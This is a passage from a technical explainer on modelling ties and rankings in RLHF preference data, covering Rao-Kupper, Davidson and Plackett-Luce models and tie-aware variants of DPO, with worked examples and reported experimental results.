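The tie probability is one minus the two win probabilities. When θ = 1, the threshold is zero, ties have zero probability and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. Two equally strong responses tie with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1), which is 1/3 when θ = 2 and 1/2 when θ = 3.

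### The Davidson model

Davidson started from Luce's choice axiom, under which adding a tie as an option should not change the odds of y₁ winning against y₂ winning. These odds should remain λ₁ to λ₂, as in Bradley-Terry, so the two win probabilities must be kλ₁ and kλ₂ for some number k.

The axiom does not say how often ties occur. A model in which every pair ties 20% of the time would satisfy it too. Davidson added the requirement that the probability of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, so that ties are most common between equals:

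P(tie) = ν√(kλ₁ · kλ₂) = kν√(λ₁λ₂).

Since the three probabilities sum to one, k must be 1 / (λ₁ + λ₂ + ν√(λ₁λ₂)), which gives

P(y₁ wins) = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + ν√(λ₁λ₂)),

P(y₂ wins) = λ₂ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + ν√(λ₁λ₂)),

P(tie) = ν√(λ₁λ₂) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + ν√(λ₁λ₂)).

Setting ν to zero gives Bradley-Terry. Some papers, including one by Chen and colleagues, write the tie term as 2ν√(λ₁λ₂), so their values of ν are half as large for the same model. In terms of rewards, the logarithm of the tie term is (r₁ + r₂)/2 + log ν, so a tie acts like a third item whose score is the average of the two responses' scores plus a constant. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) extends the model to ties among more than two items.

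Both models are also special cases of methods for graded scales, an observation Cattelan credits to Agresti (1992). With three grades (loss, tie and win), the Rao-Kupper model sets the log-odds of winning rather than not winning to r₁ − r₂ − η. The Davidson model instead sets the log-odds between neighboring grades, so the log-odds of a win rather than a tie are (r₁ − r₂)/2 − log ν. Agresti found the Davidson form easier to interpret because its odds compare single outcomes rather than groups of outcomes. Either method can handle scales with more grades, which would keep the information about strength of preference that developers usually discard.

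### The two models on the same pairs

Suppose two responses have strengths 3 and 1, a reward gap of about 1.1. Bradley-Terry predicts that the stronger one wins with probability 0.75. In the Rao-Kupper model with θ = 2, the stronger one wins with probability 3/(3 + 2 × 1) = 0.60 and the weaker one with probability 1/(1 + 2 × 3) = 0.14, which leaves 0.26 for a tie. In the Davidson model with ν = 1, the denominator is 3 + 1 + √3 = 5.73, so the stronger response wins with probability 0.52, the weaker one wins with probability 0.17, and they tie with probability 0.30.

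These values of θ and ν make the comparison fair because each makes two equal responses tie a third of the time. The table also includes a pair of equal responses and a very unequal pair.

| Strengths | Model | Win | Tie | Loss | Wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | Rao-Kupper | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | Davidson | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 3 and 1 | Rao-Kupper | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 4.2 |
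| 3 and 1 | Davidson | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 3 |
| 100 and 1 | Rao-Kupper | 0.980 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 197 |
| 100 and 1 | Davidson | 0.901 | 0.090 | 0.009 | 100 |

Only the Davidson model keeps the ratio of wins to losses equal to the ratio of strengths. Under Rao-Kupper, strengths of 3 and 1 give a ratio of 4.2 when θ = 2, and the ratio approaches 9, the square of 3, as θ grows. The weaker response wins only when chance overcomes both the gap in strength and the threshold, so a high threshold removes a larger share of its wins than of its opponent's.

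Discarding the ties and fitting Bradley-Terry to the remaining votes recovers the right strengths if raters follow the Davidson model. If they follow Rao-Kupper, it exaggerates the difference, giving a strength ratio of 4.2 instead of 3. Counting each tie as half a win understates the difference under both models, giving a ratio of about 2.7 for Rao-Kupper and 2.1 for Davidson.

The models also differ in how they divide ties between the two responses when raters must choose. In the Rao-Kupper model, a rater without a tie button picks the response that seems better, however small the perceived difference. For strengths of 3 and 1, the stronger response would receive 58% of the former ties. Under the choice axiom it would receive 75%, because the odds of 3 to 1 hold with or without the button. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) uses the Rao-Kupper formula but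 assumes that raters forced to choose flip a coin, which would make the share 50%. Asking raters who have just declared a tie to pick a response anyway would help decide between these assumptions.

### What a single tie parameter leaves out

In both models the probability of a tie depends only on the gap between two scores, so every evenly matched pair must have the same tie rate, which real data can contradict. In the survey of Vienna students, Cattelan first counted each answer of "no preference" as half a choice for each university. She then fitted a threshold model like Rao-Kupper, but with normal instead of logistic noise. The probability of preferring London to Paris fell from 0.66 to 0.61, with 0.11 for no preference and 0.28 for Paris. The scores barely changed and the ranking stayed the same, although she warns that the ranking can change when there are many ties.

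By her estimates, Barcelona and St. Gallen are almost level, with Milan slightly behind. Her fitted threshold implies that about 12% of students should have no preference between Barcelona and St. Gallen, and about 12% between Barcelona and Milan. The actual shares were 8% and 22%. Students were divided over Barcelona and St. Gallen, choosing them 134 and 144 times, whereas many more were indifferent between Barcelona and Milan. A tie outcome can in principle distinguish indifference from disagreement, but a single parameter sets only an average tendency to tie for the whole dataset.

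The models also cannot distinguish a tie between two excellent answers from a tie between two useless ones, because the gap between the scores can be the same. Cattelan points out that a person who likes every item and a person who dislikes them all can make identical choices, so comparisons alone cannot show which person is which. A model with one tie outcome has to merge Chatbot Arena's "equally bad" votes with the ties between good answers.

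Some raters declare a tie after careful reading, but others may click the middle button to finish sooner. These careless ties are as likely for an obvious choice as for a close one, whereas in both models the probability of a tie falls toward zero as the gap in strength widens. In the Rao-Kupper example, responses with strengths of 100 and 1 tie with a probability of only 1.5%, so a few careless ties on such pairs can pull the fitted scores together. The effect is weaker in the Davidson model, where the same tie has a probability of 9%.

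Cattelan reviews several ways in which statisticians have relaxed the single threshold. Thresholds can vary from rater to rater, either at random or with known characteristics such as age. Raters can also belong to hidden groups with different thresholds and scores. In Robert Henery's model of chess results, the threshold for a draw depends on the players. Thresholds for individual raters could help to separate careful indifference from inattention, but only with several judgments from each rater.

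However well a single threshold fits the ties, both models still put all responses on one scale, so neither can represent a cycle.

### A tie parameter for each pair of chatbots

Chatbot Arena has enough votes to test a more flexible model. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* reports that the original Rao-Kupper and Davidson models had errors of more than 10% on ties. It therefore gives each pair of chatbots i and j its own tie parameter, ηᵢⱼ, and exp(ηᵢⱼ) replaces θ or ν in the formulas.

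The votes cover 3,455 pairs, and fitting a separate number to each would invite overfitting. The researchers instead built the tie parameters from k fitted numbers for each chatbot:

ηᵢⱼ = gᵢ · φⱼ + gⱼ · φᵢ.

Here gᵢ is the list of k fitted numbers for chatbot i, and φᵢ is a list of k fixed numbers taken from cosine waves. The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. The fixed numbers let the fitted ones produce different tie rates for different pairs, but they do not describe the chatbots. The researchers added the two chatbots' contributions because multiplying them would have let a low value for one chatbot suppress the tie parameter whatever the other's value. With 129 chatbots, there are 1,290 tie parameters when k = 10 and 2,580 when k = 20, compared with one in the original models.

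The table gives the typical error in the predicted number of ties for a pair, giving more weight to pairs with more votes. The researchers measured it on all the votes used for fitting, then in a separate test on a held-out random tenth of the data.

| Tie parameters | Rao-Kupper, fitted data | Rao-Kupper, held-out data | Davidson, fitted data | Davidson, held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all pairs | 103.5 | 67.4 | 109.8 | 70.0 |
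| k = 1 | 99.2 | 74.3 | 90.1 | 42.7 |
| k = 10 | 23.1 | 32.1 | 25.7 | 31.4 |
| k = 20 | 16.8 | 66.4 | 17.2 | 73.4 |

The error fell to about a sixth of its original size on the fitted data. On the held-out data it halved at k = 10, but almost all of that gain disappeared at k = 20, where the model was fitting noise. The improvement at k = 10 also depends on how the pairs are weighted. When every pair counted equally, regardless of its number of votes, the Rao-Kupper predictions for held-out data were no better than with a single tie parameter, while the Davidson predictions improved by about a tenth. The benefit for Rao-Kupper therefore seems to come mainly from pairs with many votes.

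The improvement for a single vote is tiny. Over the fitted votes, the geometric mean of the probability that the Rao-Kupper model gave to the actual outcome rose from 36.4% to 36.6% at k = 20. Better tie rates for each pair can't remove the uncertainty about what one visitor will prefer on one prompt.

When the tie parameter differs between pairs, strong stochastic transitivity can fail. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. If A and C tie unusually often, A's win rate against C, counting ties as half a win, can be lower than its win rate against B. Cycles remain impossible because the chatbot with the higher score always wins more often than it loses.

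The choice of model hardly changed the ranking. The researchers compared 30 models, including Bradley-Terry with ties discarded and with ties as half-wins, using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Every correlation was between 0.96 and 1, so any two models ordered at least 98% of chatbot pairs the same way. The top chatbots' positions were stable, and most of the movement was lower down. The differences depended less on the tie parameters than on another extension, which lets the amount of noise differ between pairs. The paper features the ranking from a Rao-Kupper model with both extensions and k = 20, although this model's overall error on held-out data was slightly higher than the original Rao-Kupper model's, at 55.8 compared with 52.8.

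Chatbot Arena has about 400 votes per pair of models on average, but RLHF datasets often have only one comparison per pair of responses, which is too few to fit a separate tie parameter for each pair. A reward model must therefore either use one tie parameter for all pairs or learn to predict from the text which responses raters will find hard to tell apart.

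## Training reward models and policies on tied pairs

A developer whose raters declare ties can discard the tied pairs, make the raters choose anyway, count each tie as half a win for each response, or train on the tie probability from a model such as Rao-Kupper. Discarding is common. According to Chen and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3 team left out pairs of similar responses, and the Qwen2 team paired only the best and worst of several samples. Discarding ties is simple, but it loses judgments that may have been expensive to collect.

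### How each treatment moves the scores

Let d be the reward margin r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). In DPO, d is the whole expression inside σ in the loss. Training lowers d when the derivative of the loss with respect to d is positive and raises d when the derivative is negative. The update is stronger when the derivative is larger in magnitude.

If a rater has to choose and picks y₁, the loss is −log σ(d) and its derivative is σ(d) − 1. This is negative at every margin, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. If the rater picks y₂, the derivative is σ(d). A half-win for each response averages the two:

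½(σ(d) − 1) + ½σ(d) = σ(d) − ½.

One way to train a reward model on ties is to use the Bradley-Terry loss and count each tie as half a win for each response. The gradient is then zero when the two responses have equal scores, and otherwise training pulls the scores together. If annotators have to pick a winner and choose at random, the gradient is the same on average. But most datasets have only one label per pair, and a large network can memorize that label and keep widening the gap between the scores.

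For a Rao-Kupper tie with threshold α (the η of the previous section), the loss is −log σ(d − α) − log σ(−d − α) plus a constant. Its derivative is

σ(d + α) − σ(α − d).

This equals the model's probability that y₁ wins minus its probability that y₂ wins. The gradient for a tie under Davidson, or a half-win under Bradley-Terry, is half the difference between the model's two win probabilities. The table compares the gradients when y₁ scores higher. Under both the Davidson model and the Rao-Kupper model with α = 1.1, equally good responses tie half the time.

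| Treatment of the tie | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice of y₁ | −0.27 | −0.12 | −0.02 |
| Forced choice of y₂ | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Half-win for each | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Davidson tie | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Rao-Kupper tie, α = 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Rao-Kupper tie, α = 1.1 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Rao-Kupper tie, α = 4 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

With α = 4, the gradient is close to zero well inside the threshold, so two tied responses can keep somewhat different scores. This fits the idea that a tie only shows that the difference is too small to notice. The thresholds used in practice are much lower, and at those values a Rao-Kupper tie pulls the scores together more strongly than a half-win does. Near d = 0, the tie has the weaker pull only if α is above about 1.76, and equally good responses would then tie more than 70% of the time. As α approaches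 zero, the tie's pull approaches twice that of a half-win.

The threshold also changes how the model learns from clear preferences. The loss on a Rao-Kupper win is −log σ(d − α), with derivative −σ(α − d). When the margin d reaches the threshold α, the gradient still has size 0.5, the same as for a Bradley-Terry win between equal scores. Training therefore pushes clear pairs further apart than Bradley-Terry training does, even if the dataset contains no ties. Any difference in results between Rao-Kupper training and ordinary DPO may therefore come from this offset as well as from the treatment of ties.

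In DPO, a margin of zero means that the odds between the two responses are the same under the policy as under the reference policy, not that the policy is equally likely to write both. If the reference is 100 times as likely to write y₁ as y₂, a policy that fits the tie perfectly is too. At the start of training the policy is the reference, so every margin is zero and tied pairs have no gradient under the half-win, Davidson or Rao-Kupper loss. They take effect only once the clear pairs have started to move the policy, and they then push their own margins back toward zero.

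### DPO-RK and DPO-D

Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley-Terry probability in DPO with the Rao-Kupper and Davidson probabilities and called the results DPO-RK and DPO-D. They assumed that equally good responses tie half the time, which sets α to about 1.1.

They knew of no substantial dataset with human-labeled ties, so they built their own. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence from the 7-billion-parameter BLOOMZ-mt model and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of quality. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores as a tied pair. For summarization, they trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with ordinary DPO on all the data, then treated the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt as a tie. This gave about 14,000 ties, or 15% of the pairs.

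Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO training, with the marginally better response labeled as the winner, worsened results at almost every KL divergence from the reference policy. It also kept the trained policy closer to the reference, especially in translation, where half the pairs were ties.

DPO-RK and DPO-D avoided this loss of quality. Trained on both clear and tied pairs, they did about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, but at a smaller KL divergence. At a given divergence, they did better. A stronger KL penalty alone cannot explain this, because the comparison covered a range of β.

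Staying close to the reference helped models avoid long, repetitive translations. On Chinese-to-English translation, ordinary DPO with clear pairs and β = 0.1 reached a KL divergence of 174 and produced such translations, which BLEURT did not penalize. No other model on that task did this. But on French-to-English translation, DPO-RK and DPO-D also produced them at β = 0.1, so ties do not reliably prevent the problem.

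The margins on held-out Chinese translations suggest why the ties help. At β = 0.1, ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs gave tied pairs an average margin of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 13.2. It strongly favored one of two nearly equal translations, sometimes the first and sometimes the second. With DPO-RK, the average was 0.0 and the standard deviation was 1.3. The researchers also used the margins to classify held-out pairs as clear or tied under the Rao-Kupper model. Accuracy was 60.1% for ordinary DPO without ties, 67.0% for ordinary DPO with ties and 73.1% for DPO-RK. About half of the improvement came from adding the ties with forced labels, without changing the loss.

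Chen and colleagues checked their summarization ties by training on them with the winner and loser swapped in each pair. An automatic judge compared the models' summaries with 256 written by people. With β fixed at 0.3, ordinary DPO won 58.6% of the time with the original labels and 60.9% with the swapped ones, so the direction of the labels evidently contained little information. The two tie models, DPO-RK and DPO-D, won 68.0% and 68.8%. Each figure has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the difference between the tie models is too small to show which is better, but both probably beat ordinary DPO, which has to treat one summary in each tie as the winner.

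### TODO

In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) also put the Rao-Kupper model into DPO, usually with α = 0.5. Most of their ties came from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had given both responses the same quality score in 17% of pairs. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on sets of 20,000 pairs with different shares of ties and compared the results with ordinary DPO on the same pairs. The table shows average scores on six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

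| Share of ties | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, TODO | Llama 3, DPO | Llama 3, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.24 | 71.02 | 70.75 | 71.03 |
| 10% | 70.58 | 71.06 | 70.68 | 70.86 |
| 20% | 70.78 | 71.17 | 70.42 | 70.98 |
| 30% | 65.57 | 67.37 | 70.52 | 71.13 |

TODO scored higher than DPO in every row, but by far the largest gap, 4.8 points, is for Mistral trained on data with no ties. Without ties, TODO is just DPO with a fixed offset. Raising the share of ties to 20% added only 0.15 points to TODO's score. These benchmarks also measure preference learning only indirectly. Llama 3 scored 71.06 before any preference training, and neither method changed that score much.

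A more direct test used 1,500 held-out UltraFeedback pairs with a clear winner. Training on tied pairs lowered TODO's accuracy on this test with Mistral from 77.2% to 76.4%, a difference of 12 pairs.

Guo and colleagues also trained Mistral on human votes from Chatbot Arena, including real ties. When ties made up 17% of the training pairs, TODO's accuracy rose from 76.8% to 78.5% with a tie threshold of α = 0.1, while DPO's fell from 77.5% to 76.3%. This is the best evidence for a tie loss on human labels, but the size of the gain depends on the threshold. With α = 0.5, TODO's accuracy rose only from 77.5% to 77.9%.

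Higher thresholds made training unstable, and it diverged on one of the four training sets at α = 0.8 and on three at α = 1.2. Chen and colleagues reported no such problem at 1.1, probably because of a difference in β. The margin is β times the change in the log-odds between two responses, so a threshold that works at one β can be far too high at a smaller one. A margin of 1.1 requires a change of 11 when β is 0.1 and 110 when β is 0.01, the value in TODO.

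### Forced choices and the Bradley-Terry model with ties

Liu, Ge and Zhu show that if raters follow the Rao-Kupper model but flip a coin instead of declaring a tie, a Bradley-Terry reward model learns a margin d̂ in place of the true margin d:

d̂ = d + log((2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−d))), where θ = e^α.

The added term always has the opposite sign to d, so the learned margin is too small. The error is at most log((1 + θ²) / 2θ), which is 0.22 for θ = 2 and 0.96 for θ = 5. Counting ties as half-wins causes exactly the same error.

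This bias changes the strength of preferences but not their order, since a larger true margin always gives a larger learned one. It makes the optimal policy favor the better response less strongly, much as a higher β would. Tuning β therefore corrects for some of the bias without modeling ties.

Liu, Ge and Zhu proposed a correction for datasets without ties and tested it on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. With θ = 5, the correction raised the accuracy of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model from 53.3% to 60.4%. All four accuracies in that test are multiples of 1/240, which suggests that the test used only 240 pairs. The 2.8-billion-parameter version with the correction beat ordinary DPO in 55.8% of decided comparisons judged by Llama 3 70B and 53.7% of those judged by Qwen2 72B.

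These gains may not come from removing the bias. As the researchers describe it, the procedure treats the current margin as d̂, solves the formula for d and puts d into the Bradley-Terry loss. Since d is further from zero than d̂, the loss reaches its minimum at an even smaller fitted margin than before. Undoing the bias would require the opposite substitution, treating the current margin as d and using the smaller d̂ in the loss.

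They also trained policies directly on ties, using a version of DPO they call TDPO. Because they had no human labels for ties, they asked Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B whether the two responses in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama labeled 847 as ties and Qwen labeled 3,553. Because ties were so rare, the researchers built smaller training sets with a larger share of them. One model then judged the policies trained on the other's labels.

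TDPO's win rate against ordinary DPO rose with the share of ties, and was well above 50% when the training set contained only ties. But in that case TDPO has no gradient at the start, so the policy should stay at the reference, and the comparison is between an essentially untrained model and one trained on arbitrary winners. The result is good evidence that forced labels on tied pairs do harm, but not that the tie loss taught the model anything. Results on mixed datasets were less consistent. With Llama's labels and Qwen as judge, TDPO won more than half the time once ties exceeded 20% of the data, and it did slightly worse with the roles reversed.

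Another approach infers ties during training. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) combines three losses for each pair, which treat its label as correct, reversed or a tie, with weights that depend on the policy's current margin, d. The tie loss is log(1 + e^|d|), which is the same as the loss for labelling the currently lower-scoring response as preferred. Its gradient is at least 0.5 in size however small the margin. When the scores are nearly equal, this is much larger than the gradient from counting a tie as half a win for each response.

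This method won 60.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, averaged over 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, while the next-best method won 55.5%. The average doesn't separate the benefit of handling ties from that of reversing wrong labels. The pairs treated as ties can also differ from those a rater would call ties. The method compares each pair's margin with a running average, so a pair is treated as most like a tie when its margin is typical for the data, and a typical margin can be well above zero later in training.

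### Graded labels

A rater's answer can be more informative than a win, loss or tie. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, turn each possible answer into a number Z between 0 and 1. For example, "better" becomes 1, "slightly better" 0.75, "same" 0.5, "slightly worse" 0.25 and "worse" 0. The loss is

−Z log σ(d) − (1 − Z) log σ(−d),

and its derivative is σ(d) − Z. A tie is then a half-win. A label of "slightly better" has its lowest loss at a margin of log 3, about 1.1, whereas an ordinary win has no finite margin at which the loss is lowest. Graded labels can therefore stop training from exaggerating weak preferences.

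The method relies on the assumption that, for any pair, the average of Z over raters equals the probability that a random member of the population prefers y₁. The researchers compare this with a competition, reported by Francis Galton, to guess the weight of an ox, where the average of 787 guesses was a pound off. To make the assumption more plausible, they suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response.

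If the assumption holds, graded labels are less noisy than binary labels but have the same expected loss, because the loss is linear in Z. Suppose 80% of people prefer y₁. Binary labels are 1 in 80% of cases and 0 in 20%, with a variance of 0.16. With a tie option, the labels could be 1 in 60% of cases and 0.5 in 40%. The average is still 0.8, but the variance is 0.06. With the five labels above, a mix of 80% "slightly better" and 20% "better" gives a variance of 0.01.

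Liu, Pan and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. Flipping a coin that comes up 1 with probability Z turns a graded label Z into a binary one and adds only noise. They show that binary labels therefore have at least as high a Rademacher complexity as graded ones. Rademacher complexity measures how easily a class of models can fit random noise, and a lower value gives a tighter guarantee on performance with new data. The same result applies to DPO.

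The proof does not cover raters who violate the assumption. Counting a tie as half a win is unbiased only if the raters who declare ties would split evenly when forced to choose. If most of them would pick the better response, half-wins understate the preference for that response, and collecting more data will not correct the error.

The researchers used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to estimate the true probability for each pair in a dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs. They then generated labels that satisfied the assumption by construction and trained two small reward models on them. The table gives their accuracy, averaged over five runs, on RewardBench, a benchmark with different data from the training set.

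| Training labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding the tie option. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the differences were half a percentage point or less. The researchers' labeling method also favors the tie option. When the reward model preferred y₁ with probability 0.65, the binary label was wrong 35% of the time, but the three-level label was always a win for y₁ or a tie. Real raters sometimes pick the worse response even when they can choose a tie.

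In a second experiment, Liu, Pan and colleagues fixed the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. Replacing three quarters of the clear pairs with ties changed accuracy on RewardBench from 76.6% to 77.5% for Llama and from 83.2% to 82.4% for Gemma, which is within the variation between runs. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the original dataset rose slightly for both models. Training only on ties failed because a model can fit them by giving every response the same score. Even a 25% share of ties greatly reduced overconfidence, lowering the loss on held-out pairs from 1.04 to 0.33 for Llama and from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma.

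The researchers argue that a reward model needs no separate tie probability, since RLHF uses only the model's scores. They also object that the Rao-Kupper model has a threshold to tune, and that five grades would require more thresholds. However, *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) shows that a reward model can learn its thresholds during training. On 448 test examples from HelpSteer2, a dataset with graded preferences, this model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time, compared with 16.1% when the thresholds were fitted after training an ordinary reward model. Learning the thresholds is therefore useful for predicting raters' answers, but better predictions of the grade don't necessarily lead to a better policy.

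### The tie loss or the extra data

A researcher could test whether the tie loss itself helps by training twice on the same clear and tied pairs, once counting ties as half-wins and once using a tie model. A third run, on the clear pairs alone with the Rao-Kupper offset, would measure the effect of the offset. None of these studies reports all three runs, but together their results suggest where the gains come from.

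The offset seems to explain much of TODO's advantage, since the largest gain appeared without any ties. The experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Liu, Ge and Zhu mainly show that labeling one of two equal responses as the winner does harm, which discarding the ties also avoids. Chen and colleagues' best results with ties were no better than ordinary DPO's best results without them, but keeping the ties gave similar quality with less drift from the reference model.

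Little evidence suggests that the exact form of the tie probability matters. DPO-RK and DPO-D performed almost identically, although their tie gradients differ by a factor of two to three at moderate margins. Liu, Pan and colleagues got their gains by counting a tie as half a win for each response, without modelling a tie probability. Their second experiment suggests that ties can replace many clear pairs, but they did not train on the remaining clear pairs alone, so it is unclear how much the ties contributed.

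Half-wins are a sensible default for a developer who already has tie labels, because they keep the tied pairs and add no threshold parameter. A tie model is worth the extra parameter when the developer needs to predict how often raters will tie, or needs accurate reward gaps and has evidence that half-wins shrink them. Researchers would have to show that a tie model beats half-wins on human-labeled ties to justify it as a way of training better policies.

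## Plackett-Luce models for rankings of several responses

A rater who has read a prompt and several responses can rank the responses with little extra reading, and the ranking contains more information than one comparison. The Plackett-Luce model assigns a probability to every possible ranking, using one score per response.

### A ranking as a series of choices

Each time the rater picks the best remaining response, a response's chance of being picked is its share of the total strength still available. If y₁ to yₙ are in order from best to worst and each strength λ is e^r, the ranking has probability

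P(y₁ > y₂ > … > yₙ) = ∏ₖ λₖ / (λₖ + λₖ₊₁ + … + λₙ),

where k runs from 1 to n − 1. Suppose A, B and C have strengths 3, 2 and 1.

| Ranking | Two choices | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3/6 × 2/3 | 0.33 |
| A, C, B | 3/6 × 1/3 | 0.17 |
| B, A, C | 2/6 × 3/4 | 0.25 |
| B, C, A | 2/6 × 1/4 | 0.08 |
| C, A, B | 1/6 × 3/5 | 0.10 |
| C, B, A | 1/6 × 2/5 | 0.07 |

With two responses there is only one choice to make, so the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂). Bradley-Terry also holds for each pair within a longer ranking. For example, A is above B in three rows of the table, and their probabilities sum to 0.60, which equals 3/(3 + 2). The model therefore satisfies strong stochastic transitivity however many responses raters rank.

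The Plackett-Luce probabilities of the six strict rankings of three responses sum to one, so allowing ties requires an extension such as the Davidson-Luce model. Without one, a developer has to order tied responses arbitrarily before computing the likelihood, whereas a developer who splits the ranking into pairs can leave out the tied pair.

However, rankings can have Bradley-Terry probabilities for every pair without following Plackett-Luce. A rater could build the ranking from the bottom, repeatedly eliminating one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to 1/λ. Every pair would have the same probabilities as before, but A would come first 53% of the time instead of 50%. Plackett-Luce thus adds an assumption about how raters build their rankings.

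### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Luce's choice axiom, which fixes the odds between two options whatever the others are, is also known as independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). It holds at every step of a Plackett-Luce ranking. For any responses x and y, and any sets S and T that contain both,

P(x from S) / P(y from S) = P(x from T) / P(y from T).

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows what goes wrong when two responses mean the same thing. Suppose a model guesses people's favorite pet, and half of them prefer dogs and half cats. People offered "dog" and "cat" would choose each half the time. Adding "feline", a synonym for "cat", lowers the probability of "dog" to 1/3, because IIA keeps the odds between any two answers even. But dog lovers would still choose "dog", so it should get 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. A mixture of Plackett-Luce models can represent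 this.

Duplicates can also reverse the learned rewards. In another example from the same paper, 60% of people prefer one kind of response and 40% prefer another. Raters see two equally good responses of the majority's kind, y₁ and y₂, and one of the minority's kind, y₃. The majority splits evenly between y₁ and y₂, so 30% of raters choose each of them and 40% choose y₃. A model that fits these choices must give y₃ the highest reward.

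Full rankings change the result. If raters order y₁ and y₂ at random, the fitted strength of y₃ relative to y₁ depends on the data and the loss:

| Data from each rater | Loss | Strength of y₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Favorite only | Plackett-Luce (one choice) | 1.33 |
| Full ranking | Plackett-Luce | 0.50 |
| Full ranking | Bradley-Terry on all pairs | 0.67 |

Only the last row matches the 40-to-60 odds with which people choose y₃ over y₁ when they compare just those two. The full Plackett-Luce likelihood gives the right order here but overestimates the duplicates relative to y₃. If 55% of people preferred y₃, it would still give y₃ a strength of only 0.98, just below the others, while splitting the rankings into pairs would correctly give 1.22.

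When raters report only their favorite, Xu, Dong and colleagues prove that the reversal can be complete. They assume that all responses of one kind are equivalent and that the reference policy writes the majority's kind with probability q. With enough data on lists of n responses, both reward modeling and DPO lead to a policy that writes only the minority's kind if the majority's share of raters is below

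(q − qⁿ) / (1 − qⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ).

When q is 0.8, this threshold is 0.66 for lists of four and approaches 0.8 for long lists. A 60% majority would therefore lose with lists of four, because the reference policy already writes so many responses that the majority likes.

They also tested a real reward model, built on a small PaLM 2 model, with the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 usually gave a short answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. GPT-4 also simulated the annotator, with instructions to prefer informative answers 70% of the time and concise ones 30%. When trained on pairs, the reward model correctly predicted about 70% of choices in new pairs. When trained on lists of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, it predicted fewer than half, although the annotator still chose a GPT-4 answer from the lists about 70% of the time. The experiment used only one prompt and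 simulated choices, but the cause is clear. The three similar GPT-4 answers split 70% of the choices, so each got about 23%, while the short answer got 30%. Products that offer users several drafts and record which one they choose collect this kind of data.

Duplicates can distort the result even with pairs if a policy's log-probabilities serve as the rewards. Suppose 60% of people prefer one idea to another, and the preferred idea has 10 equivalent wordings while the other has 100. Fitting the pairs makes each wording of the preferred idea 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the other, so the preferred idea gets only 15/115, or 13%, of the total probability. Long answers have more possible wordings, so Xu, Dong and colleagues expect such training to favor long answers. With pairs, DPO avoids this problem because its rewards are relative to the reference policy.

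In social choice theory, IIA instead means that adding a third option should not change how a voting method ranks the other two. RLHF can violate this condition even though its preference model assumes the other form of IIA. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), RLHF chose the majority's favorite, B, when the data covered only R and B, but switched almost entirely to R when a third option was added. Bradley-Terry assumes that the odds between two options are fixed, but when raters disagree, the scores it learns depend on which comparisons are in the data.

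### Listwise DPO

DPO also works with rankings. For each response to a prompt, let

sₖ = β log(π(yₖ | x) / π₀(yₖ | x)).

The reward is sₖ + β log Z(x). The second term multiplies every strength by the same factor, so it cancels at each step of the ranking, as it does for pairs. This leaves the listwise DPO loss

−∑ₖ log(e^(sₖ) / (e^(sₖ) + e^(sₖ₊₁) + … + e^(sₙ))),

where k again runs from 1 to n − 1. For two responses this is ordinary DPO.

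The alternative is to apply ordinary DPO to every pair in the ranking. With three responses and a policy that still equals the reference, the listwise gradient pushes the first response's score up with a strength of 0.67 and the second's up with 0.17, and pushes the third's down with 0.83. The summed gradient from the three pairs pushes the first score up and the third down, each with a strength of 1, and does not push the second. Listwise training therefore begins by lowering the worst response's score more strongly than it raises the best one's, while pairwise training pushes both equally hard.

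### How much information a ranking contains

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared the full Plackett-Luce likelihood with InstructGPT's method of splitting each ranking into pairs. They assumed that raters follow Plackett-Luce and that the reward is a linear function of d known features, as it would be if training changed only the last layer of the reward model.

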